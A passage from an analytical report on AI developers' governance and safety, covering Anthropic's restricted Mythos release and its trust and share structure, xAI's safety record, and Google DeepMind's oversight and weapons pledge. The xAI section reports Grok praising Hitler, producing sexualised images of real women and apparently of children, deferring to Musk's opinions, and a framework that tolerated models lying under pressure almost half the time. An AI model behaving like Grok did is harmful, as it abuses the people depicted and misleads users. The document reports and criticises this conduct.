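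Anthropic therefore gave up about nine weeks of general sales. It also spent substantial resources securing critical software at no cost to its national security customers. In return, it regained some influence in Washington. Amodei discussed Mythos with senior White House officials on 17 April, and the press reported that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun using the model. Judge Lin later cited this cooperation as a reason to doubt that the government saw Anthropic as a dangerous saboteur.

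The restriction can also be seen as marketing. Telling the public that a model is too dangerous to sell widely advertises how powerful it is, and a free programme lets large organisations try it before they buy. This explanation would be fairly convincing if Mythos had been only slightly better than earlier models.

Epoch AI, a research group, examined the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). It found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but could not establish how much better the model was in practice at finding flaws. Attackers need to exploit a flaw to cause harm, so the finding supports Anthropic's reason for caution. It doesn't rule out a commercial motive, since withholding the model could also bring good publicity. If the trend held, other developers would have similar abilities within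 months, so Anthropic could give defenders a head start but could not keep those abilities from attackers for long.

OpenAI also limited the first release of a later model, GPT-5.6, but Lawfare reported in October that it did so at the government's request. Anthropic restricted Mythos on its own initiative, so its decision is better evidence of a leader's priorities. But Anthropic gave up little by doing so, and the benefits were easy to foresee.

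### When a refusal turns out to be good business

Anthropic's leaders expected caution to be profitable. Co-founder Jack Clark told Perrigo in 2024 that the company's essential bet was that "a safer technology makes more money". *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'* (Kahn, 2025) found that the company's safety reputation was helping it win large business customers. The Decoder reported that after Amodei refused the Pentagon, users pushed the Claude app to the top of the App Store, ahead of ChatGPT. The D.C. Circuit doubted that the designation had badly hurt Anthropic's reputation, noting reports that investors had since valued the company at more than $900 billion.

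The rise in value doesn't prove that the refusal paid for itself. Investors had many other reasons to want a share of a leading AI company, and they might have paid more for one with military contracts. Anthropic also avoided much of the threatened damage because Judge Lin blocked the wider ban in March. Amodei could not have counted on that ruling when he answered Hegseth in February.

A refusal should count as costly if the leader had good reason to expect a serious loss when he made it, even if he later gained from it. The Pentagon dispute is the clearest case, because Hegseth had told Amodei exactly what the punishment would be. The likely loss was much vaguer when Anthropic delayed its product in 2022, and smaller when it withheld Mythos. None of these decisions required Anthropic to stop training more capable models, so they don't show that Amodei would accept the far larger loss from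 a pause.

The behaviour of Anthropic's rivals also suggests that refusing the Pentagon was not simply good business. By May, they had seen customers reward Anthropic and the government try to exclude it, and eight companies still signed agreements with the Pentagon. They may also have disagreed with Amodei about the risks, but they evidently did not expect to profit by copying his refusal. Another such refusal by Anthropic would be weaker evidence of sacrifice, because Amodei now knows that many customers approve.

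## Anthropic's trust and founder shares: can safety priorities survive a stock market listing

When Dario Amodei refused the Pentagon's terms in February 2026, Anthropic was a private company whose investors had chosen to back founders known for caution. Its shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November, and anyone can now buy them. Anthropic and some existing shareholders sold $93.5 billion worth of shares at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026). Seven business partners, including Google, Microsoft and the chipmaker Nvidia, bought another $26 billion. At that price the company was worth roughly $1.1 trillion, well below the $1.5 trillion expected in October.

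In an ordinary company, shareholders could replace the directors if the chief executive kept giving up revenue for safety. Anthropic's founders have prevented this by dividing most of the power between themselves and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Whether this arrangement protects safety depends largely on what happens when the founders and the trustees disagree.

### Who votes on what

Anthropic set up the trust in 2023, a few months before OpenAI's board tried and failed to remove Sam Altman, so that episode can't have inspired it. The trust has places for five trustees, who have no financial stake in Anthropic. Its outside lawyers wrote in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) that Anthropic saw it as a "modest experiment".

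International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* describes the five classes of shares in Anthropic's prospectus for investors.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Financial stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | One per share, together 49.9% on general matters | Yes |
| F | The seven founders, through a company called Founder LLC | 50.1% on general matters, from a single share | None |
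| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes the "Class T directors" | None |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Google | None, except where the law requires it | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | A few special matters | None |

Each founder has one vote in Founder LLC, and the majority decides how to use the 50.1%, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Amodei therefore needs three co-founders to agree with him. The seven founders together own about 13% of the company, so any four could decide most shareholder votes while owning about 7%. Selling more shares to the public doesn't reduce their power.

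The founders lose this control only after the LLC has had fewer than three of them as members for 90 days. A 450-day transition then begins, after which the company cancels the Class F and Class E shares without paying for them. Until then, a very small group could be in charge. For example, if three founders were left, two could direct the 50.1%.

### How many directors the trust controls

The board has seven seats, and press accounts differ on how many belong to the trust. NDTV Profit reports that the trust can elect and remove a majority, which would be four. According to a more exact Associated Press report published by Boston 25 News, the trust elects three directors by itself, and other shareholders, in practice the founders, elect three. The trust nominates the seventh, but nobody can appoint or remove that director without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the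 founders are likely to control. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, also called one of the trust's seats "trickier" than the others.

The trust therefore controls three seats and shares control of a fourth. It elects a majority of the board, but it cannot do so against the founders' wishes.

Nasdaq normally requires an independent nominating committee, but it exempts companies in which one holder can elect most of the board. Anthropic qualifies because its trust can do so. According to a Reuters report in The Standard, the company has used the exemption to give a committee seat to Daniela Amodei, its president and a founder, who is Dario Amodei's sister. The committee limits the trust's board majority.

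### If the trustees want to stop a release

Suppose Anthropic finishes a new model, and test results convince its trustees that the model would help amateurs make biological weapons. Amodei has seen the same results but thinks the safeguards are good enough, and he wants to start selling the model next week.

The trustees would first have to find out about the problem. Anthropic's charter entitles them to advance notice of certain major board actions, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, but a release might never come before the board. Anthropic also needs their approval for Risk Reports that rely mainly on the danger from rivals' models, but Amodei isn't making that argument here. If the trustees found out in time, they could advise him to wait, but he could reject that advice immediately.

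The trustees would next approach the directors. A board can order its chief executive to delay a product, and this one could probably meet within days. But the trustees can't tell directors how to vote, even directors they elected, because directors owe their duties to the company. A delay would need four of the seven votes. The founders' three directors would probably support Amodei, so the trustees would need all three of their own directors and the seventh.

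If one of the trust's own directors sided with Amodei, the trustees could remove that person. They hold the only Class T share and don't have to persuade other shareholders, so the vote might take only days. Finding a replacement willing to join the board during a fight would probably take weeks. If the seventh director sided with Amodei, the trustees would be stuck unless the nominating committee helped. The law professor Stavros Gadinis told the Associated Press that the trustees "may not be able to remove a majority" of the board.

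With four votes, the directors could order a delay and dismiss Amodei if he ignored them. The trust can do neither directly. In 2023 an Anthropic spokesperson told TheWrap that the trust could not remove the chief executive or any other employee (*After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*). This was true, but it left out that the directors the trust elects could vote to do so.

TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* reports that year Brian Israel, Anthropic's top lawyer, assured worried investors and customers that what had happened at OpenAI couldn't happen at Anthropic. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had spoken to Anthropic while it was designing the trust, thought it could. Hadfield was right on the legal point, because four directors could still dismiss Amodei.

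Keeping him out would be harder. Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. In 2023, OpenAI's employees could only threaten to leave. Anthropic's could do the same, but they also have Class E votes, which depend almost entirely on how many shares they have pledged to charity. Those employees may be unusually committed to the company's mission and may also be unusually loyal to its founders.

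Unless the board told him otherwise, Amodei could put the model on sale while the trustees were still looking for a new director. A new board majority could still switch the model off later, because Anthropic keeps its models' weights and sells only access. But that wouldn't undo any misuse that had already happened, or any harm done by agents working inside the company. The trust is therefore better suited to changing the board over a year or two than to stopping a particular model within a week.

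### What the listing adds to the pressure

By 10 November, Anthropic had committed to $900.9 billion in purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Many of the payments stretch to 2045, but $70.7 billion is due in the year to September 2027. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, which would come to $67.2 billion over a year, slightly less than the payments due. The company might have to pay another $150 billion to $175 billion under agreements that set no fixed amount, according to The National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1*.

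Anthropic can't cancel most of its big cloud computing contracts, and it must pay whether or not it uses the computers. If it stopped training new models for six months, its revenue might stall while those bills stayed the same.

Business partners can also apply pressure without votes. About 48% of Anthropic's revenue comes through online marketplaces run by partners such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, all of which sell competing models. Many of Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees also own shares, and those who think a delay is right can now look up how much money it costs them.

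The money from the listing reduces the financial pressure on Anthropic, at least for a while. The company had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June. With roughly $118 billion more from the share sales, it could pay the first year's bill more than three times over. It could therefore afford to hold back a model for several months, but it would have a much harder time giving up the growth that its later payments depend on.

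Anthropic warned investors in its filing that its structure could lead to decisions that hurt its financial performance and "may negatively impact the value of our Class A common stock" (quoted in The Straits Times, *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*). After this warning, shareholders would find it harder to complain that a costly delay surprised them. The company also said that the damages from a catastrophic AI incident could be too large to insure, which gives even investors who care only about returns some reason to want caution.

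Mowshowitz nevertheless thought the filing played down both the danger and how much Anthropic would give up for safety. He also thought Anthropic's core business plan was to use AI to improve AI, which the company says it must achieve to avoid losing to its rivals. A trustee who wanted to slow that work would be opposing the plan that investors had just put money into.

### Protection from investors, and from everyone else

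The main argument for the design is that investors can't remove the founders for being careful. If Amodei refused another large contract and the shares fell by a third, shareholders could sell, but they couldn't replace the directors or force through a merger. Anthropic acknowledged in the prospectus that its structure would make both harder, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*. Amodei can't decide alone how the founders' votes are cast, because he has only one of the seven votes in the LLC. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* put his stake at about 2%, too little to protect him without special shares.

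The founders have also promised to give away 80% of their wealth. At the listing price, Amodei's shares were worth about $20 billion, so he would keep about $4 billion. The pledge weakens the suspicion that he would take risks to get richer, but he still has a reason to want a high share price, since more valuable shares would pay for more charity. Anthropic has separately pledged at least 5% of its shares to a public benefit fund, which won't vote them.

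But the same votes protect the founders if their judgement gets worse. They might overestimate how safe their models are, or decide that staying ahead of competitors justifies almost anything. Investors couldn't correct them, and the trustees could do so only with help from a committee the founders are likely to control. A defender of the design could reply that someone must have final authority, and that outside investors would probably use it to demand faster growth. That is a good reason to deny investors control, but it doesn't explain why the founders need a say over the trust's fourth director.

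In 2024, AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that Anthropic hadn't published the trust's terms and that stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish it. Anthropic has since published the main voting rules in its prospectus, and companies can face legal penalties for misleading investors in a prospectus. Gadinis thought the extra openness that comes with a listing could matter as much as anything in Anthropic's corporate structure. But the rules also partly confirm the concern about stockholders, since the founders and employees can together overrule the trust.

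The founders also had influence over the trust from the start, because Anthropic's executives chose the first five trustees, according to a later note in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*. Kingston, a business ethics professor, counted only three trustees in the months before the listing: Neil "Buddy" Shah, who works in global health; Richard Fontaine, a national security specialist; and Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US central bank. Kingston thought they covered foreign policy and economic disruption fairly well but had less expertise in the danger of losing control of AI.

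The trustees don't have to be engineers to ask good questions, and since April they have been able to demand outside reviews of Risk Reports. Their choice of directors also makes some sense. Vas Narasimhan, whom they put on the board in April 2026, runs the drug company Novartis and has overseen the development and approval of more than 35 medicines, so he knows how to bring a hazardous product to market carefully. But in the weapons example, he and the trustees would still have to decide whether to believe Anthropic's scientists or the outside reviewers.

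The public benefit duty is hard to enforce, but the listing has made it easier for shareholders to sue over it. They now need only $2 million worth of shares, or about 24,000 at the listing price, instead of 2% of the company. A charity worried about AI could afford that, and so could a hedge fund that thought Anthropic was too cautious. Either would probably lose, but a lawsuit could force the directors to explain their decision.

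Some critics think guardians like the trustees are a bad idea altogether. In a paper that Fortune (2026) reported on in June, Fried argues that people appointed to protect a company's mission can harm both the investors and the mission. He thought this had happened at OpenAI, where the directors' attempt to increase safety seemed to have reduced it. His argument counts in favour of a weak trust, which is less likely to wreck the company by mistake but may also be unable to do much good when its trustees are right.

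### Whether the trust has ever opposed management

The trust is not known to have blocked a release, removed a director or publicly disagreed with Amodei. No trustee publicly objected when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause.

The trustees also seem to have been slow to use their main power, choosing directors. Under the schedule Anthropic gave in 2024, they would be able to choose three of the then five directors by that November. Anthropic didn't announce that trust-appointed directors made up a majority until Narasimhan joined, about 17 months later. Even then, outsiders couldn't tell whom the company was counting. Kingston at first assumed that the majority included Chris Liddell, a former White House official, but later thought it more likely that Anthropic was counting Daniela Amodei.

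The lack of public objections from the trustees could mean that they seldom object, or that Amodei listens when they do. Anthropic says that advising the board and management is part of the trust's job, and good advice might prevent a public dispute. OpenAI's safety committee also looked passive from outside until its chair testified in court that it had twice asked the company to delay models. No Anthropic trustee has given a similar account. Anthropic could clear up much of the doubt by publishing how often the trustees have objected to a decision and how management responded.

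## xAI: a founder who warned of AI's dangers and answers to almost no one

xAI's safety record is among the worst of any AI developer, even though Elon Musk has warned about AI for more than a decade and has far more control of his company than Dario Amodei has of Anthropic. This suggests that fear of the technology isn't enough to make a leader careful, and that investors aren't the main obstacle to safety.

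### From warning to racing

Musk has called AI an existential threat since 2014 and has campaigned for stricter regulation, as Fortune (2025) noted. He helped found OpenAI and gave it about $38 million. In March 2023 he signed an open letter in which the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks, asked every laboratory to pause training the most powerful models for at least six months. That July he announced xAI, which would train such models.

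Musk's reason for building the technology he feared goes back at least to February 2018, when he told OpenAI's staff he was leaving. Joshua Achiam, then a young safety researcher there, described the meeting at the 2026 trial. KTVU's *Live updates* quotes him as saying that Musk seemed to want to race towards AGI because he was very worried that someone else would do the wrong thing with it. Achiam told Musk in front of everyone that this sounded unsafe, and Musk snapped and called him a jackass. Amodei, who then worked at OpenAI, later gave Achiam a golden donkey trophy inscribed "Never stop being a jackass for safety".

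Achiam was testifying for a company that Musk was suing, and he holds a stake in it worth more than $50 million. But the motive he described is fairly flattering to Musk. He thought Musk wanted to hurry because he was sincerely afraid. In this account, Musk was following the simplest form of the race argument and trusted no developer but himself.

Altman testified that in earlier talks about turning OpenAI into a business, Musk wanted total control at first and suggested taking 90% of the equity. When his co-founders asked what would happen to that control if he died, Musk said perhaps it should pass to his children. Altman had even more reason than Achiam to make Musk look bad, but Musk later built a company very close to the one Altman described. Local News Matters' *The jury leaves us hanging* noted the irony that Musk argued in court for developing AGI in a nonprofit while building it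 in a for-profit company he controls.

### Nearly complete control

Musk ran xAI as a private company until 2 February 2026, when SpaceX bought it. xAI had bought X, formerly Twitter, in March 2025. Musk was on both sides of each deal, and SpaceX's prospectus, *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), accounts for both as transactions between companies under common control.

SpaceX raised $75 billion when it listed its shares in June. The sale left Musk with 82.4% of the votes, according to SiliconANGLE's *After raising record $75B in IPO, Elon Musk’s SpaceX pops 20%* (2026), down from 85.1%. His Class B shares carry ten votes each and elect a majority of the board, and his majority of all the votes lets him choose the other directors too. Fortune reported that he also used an exemption for controlled companies, so SpaceX doesn't need a majority of independent directors.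 Musk can use his votes without anyone else's agreement, whereas Amodei has to persuade three co-founders before he can use Anthropic's founder votes.

Musk does face commercial pressure. SpaceX's AI business lost $6.4 billion in 2025 and another $2.5 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Morningstar's *SpaceX’s IPO filing*. At the first-quarter rate, the money from the listing would cover about seven years of losses if SpaceX spent it on nothing else. Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026) reported that SpaceX also rents computing power to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month. Money was tighter in 2025, when xAI made most of the decisions described below, but even then a few dozen safety staff would have cost little compared with the losses.

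### Grok 4 and the missing safety report

xAI's main product is Grok, a chatbot that anyone on X can summon publicly by tagging it in a post. On 8 July 2025 Grok posted antisemitic remarks, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI deleted the posts and blamed a change to the software that controlled Grok's answers.

A day later xAI released Grok 4, a much more capable model, without a public safety report, although it had joined other developers at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 in committing to disclose what its models could do and to be open about its risk assessments. Without the report, outsiders couldn't tell whether xAI had run safety tests. The company published its first model card, a summary of a model's abilities and test results, in August 2025.

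Users also noticed that Grok 4 sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before answering. xAI explained, in a statement quoted by Nolan (2025), that the model reasoned that it had no opinion of its own and that xAI had made it, so it searched for what the company or Musk had said. xAI changed Grok's instructions and published the details.

### A framework with generous limits

xAI (2025) had published a draft safety framework in February of that year. It applied only to future models that the company had not yet started developing, so it didn't restrict anything on sale. xAI promised an updated version within three months and took six.

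The version that xAI (2025) published on 20 August set two numerical limits for releasing a model. The model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and give dishonest answers in fewer than half of the cases on a test called MASK, which compares what a model says when asked neutrally with what it says under pressure to lie.

The limit on weapons questions is the more defensible of the two. xAI had worked with outside specialists to identify the steps in making a biological or chemical weapon where a model could help most, and it used filters to block questions about them. But if each question had an independent 1 in 20 chance of getting through, an attacker who tried 20 would have a 64% chance of getting at least one answer. Real attempts aren't independent, and one answer is far from enough to make a weapon, so the danger could be much smaller.

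The limit on dishonesty is hard to take seriously, because a model that lied in 49% of the test cases would pass. AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* raised a more basic objection, that MASK has almost nothing to do with whether a model would turn catastrophically on its developers. Yet the MASK limit was the only numerical limit xAI had set for loss of control, which Musk had warned about for a decade. In the framework, xAI also called exact scenarios for losing control of AI "speculative". That's a reasonable thing to say about the details of a future disaster, but it's strange that xAI then did so little to prepare for one.

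xAI (2025) kept both limits when it rewrote the framework on 30 December to comply with California's new law. It also adopted the law's definition of a catastrophe, which starts at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. xAI's own definition had started at more than 100 deaths.

Then xAI (2026) dropped both numbers from the version that took effect on 30 June. The new text is better in some ways. In it, xAI makes safety evaluations a condition of public release, requires a full risk assessment at least once a year, and admits that the most capable models can already give attackers meaningful help with hacking. xAI now promises to go ahead only if the risks are "acceptable", but without a number, an outsider can't tell whether it has broken that promise.

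### The sexualised images

In December 2025, xAI built its image-editing tools into X. Within weeks, users were tagging Grok under photographs of real women and asking it to undress them, and Grok often did so in public.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images between 29 December and 8 January, including 23,000 that appeared to show children. The group extrapolated from a random sample containing 101 such images of children. It also counted underwear and swimwear as sexual, so many of the images may have been legal. But Gold reports in *Elon Musk’s xAI under fire for failing to rein in ‘digital undressing’* that researchers at AI Forensics, a European nonprofit, found Grok had complied when users asked it to put minors in erotic positions.

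xAI had been warned. Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, in *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*, an investigation for The Washington Post, reported that safety staff at X repeatedly told management that the tools could produce illegal sexual images of children or celebrities. X's usual defence was to compare uploads with a database of known abuse images, which doesn't work on a picture that Grok has just made. Better safeguards existed. Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, told Gold that a developer can scan a photograph for children and make the model more cautious, at the cost of slower answers, more computing and some wrongly refused requests.

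Musk's own role is fairly well documented, though largely by anonymous sources. One source told Gold that at a meeting in the weeks before the scandal, Musk was "really unhappy" about restrictions on Grok's image generator. Siddiqui and colleagues reported that he pushed staff to increase the time users spent with Grok, and that the company began training it on sexual material. Musk reposted pictures of himself and others in bikinis as the trend spread. He later said he knew of no naked images of minors made by Grok, and that xAI immediately fixed any bug that let users trick it.

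The scandal also brought in customers. Grok's average daily downloads were 72% higher in the first 19 days of January than in the same part of December, and Musk boasted about its place in the app rankings.

### What regulators changed

Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened a formal investigation of X on 12 January, as Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok* reported. California's attorney general and the European Commission followed. Later that month, X said it would block edits that put real people in revealing clothing wherever such images were illegal, and that xAI would do the same in the Grok app. Siddiqui and colleagues found that Americans could still make such images in the app.

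Musk had said that Grok's operating principle was to obey the laws of each country. Under that principle, which he evidently meant as reassurance, how well Grok protects a woman from strangers depends on where the strangers live.

The investigations have been slow. By October, Ofcom had finished gathering evidence but was still deciding whether X had complied with the law. By then the company, renamed SpaceXAI, had stopped British users from making pornography with the separate Grok app, according to CNA's *UK media regulator says concerns persist over X's handling of illegal content*. In the meantime, Reuters had found that Grok would still sexualise pictures of people even when the user said those people had not consented.

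The European investigation was also unfinished on 3 December. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, called it a critical test of how well the EU enforces its existing law on online platforms. An EU ban on tools that digitally undress people took effect that week, and Axadle's *EU Ban on Sexualized AI Deepfakes Takes Effect* traced it to the outrage over Grok.

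### Who was left to object

For most of 2025, xAI had two or three people on the team responsible for preventing major harms, such as users building cyberweapons, according to Siddiqui and colleagues. Similar teams at OpenAI and other rivals had dozens. In early December, around the time of Musk's meeting about the image generator, three senior people left: Vincent Stark, the head of product safety; Norman Mu, who led a team working on safety in training and reasoning; and Alex Chen, who was responsible for Grok's personality and behaviour.

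Jimmy Ba, a co-founder who led research and safety, left in February 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that half of the 12 founders had gone by then. Ba thanked Musk when he left and gave no sign of a quarrel over safety. Musk said some of the departures were part of a reorganisation to make xAI faster. Former employees gave The Verge a different account, relayed in Futurism's *Safety Last*. One said there was "zero safety whatsoever in the company" and that Musk regarded safety as a form of censorship. Others were simply tired of trying to catch up with competitors, so the departures can't all count as protests over safety.

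Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, sued in June 2026, claiming that the company fired him in September 2025 before he could present safety concerns to its leaders (Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026)). No court has tested his account.

After the scandal, xAI advertised for more safety staff. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) nevertheless gave the company a failing grade in July and found no evidence of a meaningful safety team. Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, xAI had not answered the institute's survey, so it may have had more safety staff than the reviewers knew about. The institute is unlikely to be hostile to Musk's concerns, since it wrote the pause letter he signed.

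### Musk's defence

Musk responds to most of this by arguing that other developers have the wrong idea of safety. He thinks that training a model to avoid offensive answers teaches it to lie, and that a powerful AI that lies is the real danger. Fortune (2025) reported that he calls Grok "maximally truth-seeking" and presents its looser restrictions as part of that. He has also argued that an AI devoted to understanding the universe would want to keep humanity around because people are interesting.

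The first part has some merit, because a model that hides what it knows is harder to supervise. The second part is much weaker, since biologists find mice interesting and still harm them in experiments. Musk's company also held Grok to a very low standard of honesty. If truth-seeking was its main protection against disaster, xAI should never have released a model that lied under pressure almost half the time.

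Musk can make a better case on openness. xAI publishes Grok's system prompts, the instructions it receives before each conversation. Because users could read these instructions, in February 2025 they found one that affected what Grok would say about misinformation spread by Musk and Donald Trump. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder, said that xAI had reversed it at once, that Musk was not involved, and that the system was working as it should. But reading a system prompt doesn't show whether a model can help make a weapon, and xAI was slow to publish its tests for that.

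Musk also defends xAI as a necessary rival to developers he distrusts. But a rival makes accidents less likely only if it is more careful than the companies it is racing, and the evidence suggests xAI is less careful. Musk could reply that he worries less about accidents than about one company controlling AGI, in which case another competitor helps even if it is no safer. That is a serious argument, but Altman says he refused Musk's terms in 2017 out of a similar concern about control of AGI.

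### Why a worried founder ran a careless company

xAI's late start helps to explain its rush to make Grok popular. The company was founded two years after Anthropic and was trying to catch up with rivals that had far more users. The late start doesn't explain the shortcomings of xAI's safety framework, because by 2025 the company had several published examples to copy. The small size of its safety team isn't much of an excuse either, because xAI's leaders decided how many people would work on safety, and Anthropic was tiny when it held back Claude in 2022.

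Musk's other priorities explain more. He may sincerely fear that AI could cause human extinction, and he has backed a California safety bill that most of the industry opposed. But he also dislikes anything he considers censorship, and he wanted Grok to grow. In everyday decisions about what Grok would draw or say, both priorities favored fewer restrictions, while his fear was about future AI and rarely required him to refuse anything now. These priorities still don't explain the weak limits on loss of control, where caution would have required little sacrifice and censorship wasn't the issue.

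All of this was worse because nobody could overrule Musk. X's safety staff saw the problem coming but had no one above him to appeal to. At OpenAI, they could at least have tried a committee with the power to delay a release. A stronger board might not have ordered a delay, particularly while downloads were rising, but it could have asked, before a regulator did, why so few people were working on safety.

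Musk could have used the same votes to delay Grok 4 or hire a hundred safety researchers, and no shareholder could have stopped him. Protecting a founder from investors doesn't make him careless, but it leaves his company about as careful as he is. In January 2026, governments had to make xAI more careful than Musk had been.

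## Google DeepMind and Meta: two laboratories inside advertising companies

Like Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis feared powerful AI long before it existed, but he has never had the final say at Google, as Musk has at xAI. Mark Zuckerberg does have the final say at Meta, and has treated AI mostly as a way to build better products. Google and Meta both earn most of their money from advertising, so their laboratories don't have to depend on revenue from their models. Hassabis and Zuckerberg could therefore be cautious more easily than Sam Altman or Dario Amodei.

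### The ethics board DeepMind asked for

Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 and sold it to Google in January 2014. Hassabis turned down a higher offer from Zuckerberg, according to Fortune's *How Demis Hassabis is leading Google through an innovator’s dilemma* (2026). *Google Beat Facebook for DeepMind, Creates Ethics Board* (Efrati, 2014) reported that Google agreed to an ethics board. Jaan Tallinn, an early investor who had not seen the negotiations himself, told an interviewer quoted by the Oxford Martin School that this promise was part of the reason DeepMind chose Google. Google also offered plenty of computing power, so safety was not the founders' only reason for accepting less money.

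Google and DeepMind signed a contract called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement. According to a magazine report relayed by 9to5Google, it gave the ethics board sole control of any artificial general intelligence DeepMind built. On paper, this was a stronger power than Anthropic's trustees have, but it applied to a technology that did not exist, while Google controlled products and budgets. Google never disclosed who sat on the board. All three DeepMind founders were rumoured to be members, which would have meant they were partly supervising themselves.

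DeepMind's leaders then spent years seeking more independence. Their proposals included a partial spin-out and a legal structure like those nonprofits use, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation recounted by Singh (2021) in *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?*. They argued that no single company should control such powerful AI. Google answered that it had put too much money into DeepMind for more independence to make sense, according to a passage quoted in *DeepMind and Google Brain are merging*.

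Hassabis told his staff in April 2021 that the talks were over. The founders had asked for a check on Google, but Fudzilla (2021) reported that an ethics board made up mainly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's work.

In April 2023, a few months after ChatGPT had alarmed Google's management, the company merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory, Google Brain, and put Hassabis in charge of both. He had more influence over Google's AI than ever, but his work was now much more closely tied to its products. *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress* (Albergotti, 2026) describes how a laboratory that had worked for years without pressure to earn money became central to Google's main products. Hassabis told Albergotti that, because of commercial pressure, the laboratory also published some research less openly than before, which he called "a shame"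 but understandable.

### The late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, on 25 March 2025, and within days anyone could use it for free. It published no safety documentation until 16 April. Google, like xAI, had promised openness at the Seoul summit a year earlier.

Google argued that the release was experimental. It said it had tested the model beforehand and would publish a full report when the model became generally available. The first document was six pages long, and Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, called it "meager". That August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul promise. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments.

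The label "experimental" is a weak excuse for late documentation when the whole public can use the model. Google's fuller documentation later showed that the model had reached an early-warning threshold for hacking ability, which outsiders would have wanted to know from the start. But Google did run the tests, and it published the results about three weeks late, a shorter delay than xAI's with Grok 4.

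### Google's weapons pledge

Google made its weapons pledge in 2018, after employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract. It promised not to build AI for weapons whose main purpose was to injure people, or for surveillance that violated international norms. Because of the pledge, Google dropped its bid for a $10 billion contract that year. Hassabis and DeepMind also signed a Future of Life Institute pledge never to support lethal autonomous weapons.

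On 4 February 2025, Google removed both prohibitions from its principles. Hassabis co-wrote the announcement, giving "a global competition taking place for AI leadership" as the reason, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*. This reason repeats the race argument and applies it to countries as well as companies.

Fourteen months later, Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. More than 580 employees signed a letter asking Sundar Pichai, who runs both Google and its parent Alphabet, to reconsider, according to Nolan's *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (2026). Some staff in London began trying to form a union.

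The fullest inside account comes from Alex Turner, who worked on safety at DeepMind and resigned over the deal in June. *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026) describes a 25-page alternative he wrote that the company could have offered the Pentagon. His proposal would have ruled out targeting without human control and created a seven-member body to review contracts. The body could have delayed a deal by at most ten days, and Google would have had to tell its AI staff once a year if executives had overruled it.

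Turner sent the proposal to Hassabis, who told him to have two senior policy people evaluate it. They passed him to their subordinates, who said he wouldn't hear back for months. Google signed the contract before then. It said only that the military "should not" use the models in certain ways, wording that Turner considered non-binding and weaker than OpenAI's.

Hassabis had by then given up on the kind of board he once wanted. Turner quotes him as doubting that such a board would "do the right thing" under real pressure. He preferred mutual trust and a direct role in decisions. Someone who had watched OpenAI's board in November 2023 might well agree. Turner replied that an executive with such a role faces the same pressure, while also owning shares in the company, having friends among the other executives and working with nobody watching.

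Turner is a disappointed campaigner, and he did not hear what Hassabis told Pichai in private. He concedes that Hassabis may have averted something worse. He also notes that Google withdrew from bidding for a drone contract, apparently after an ethics review, so the company still refused some military work.

But Hassabis's name was on the 2025 announcement, and he later told staff that Google's principles had not changed, so it is hard to present him as a worried scientist whom his employer overruled. Unlike Amodei at Anthropic, he had no power to refuse the contract on his company's behalf, but he could have objected in public. Jeff Dean, then Google's chief scientist, came closer to doing so when he signed a court brief supporting Anthropic against the Pentagon.

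### Hassabis on a pause, and who can stop a release

In January 2026, an interviewer at the World Economic Forum in Davos asked Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause in AI development if every company and country joined in. "I think so," he said, according to Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world’s too busy to help*. *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026) quotes him at greater length, describing an old dream that developers would work together scientifically as artificial general intelligence came close.

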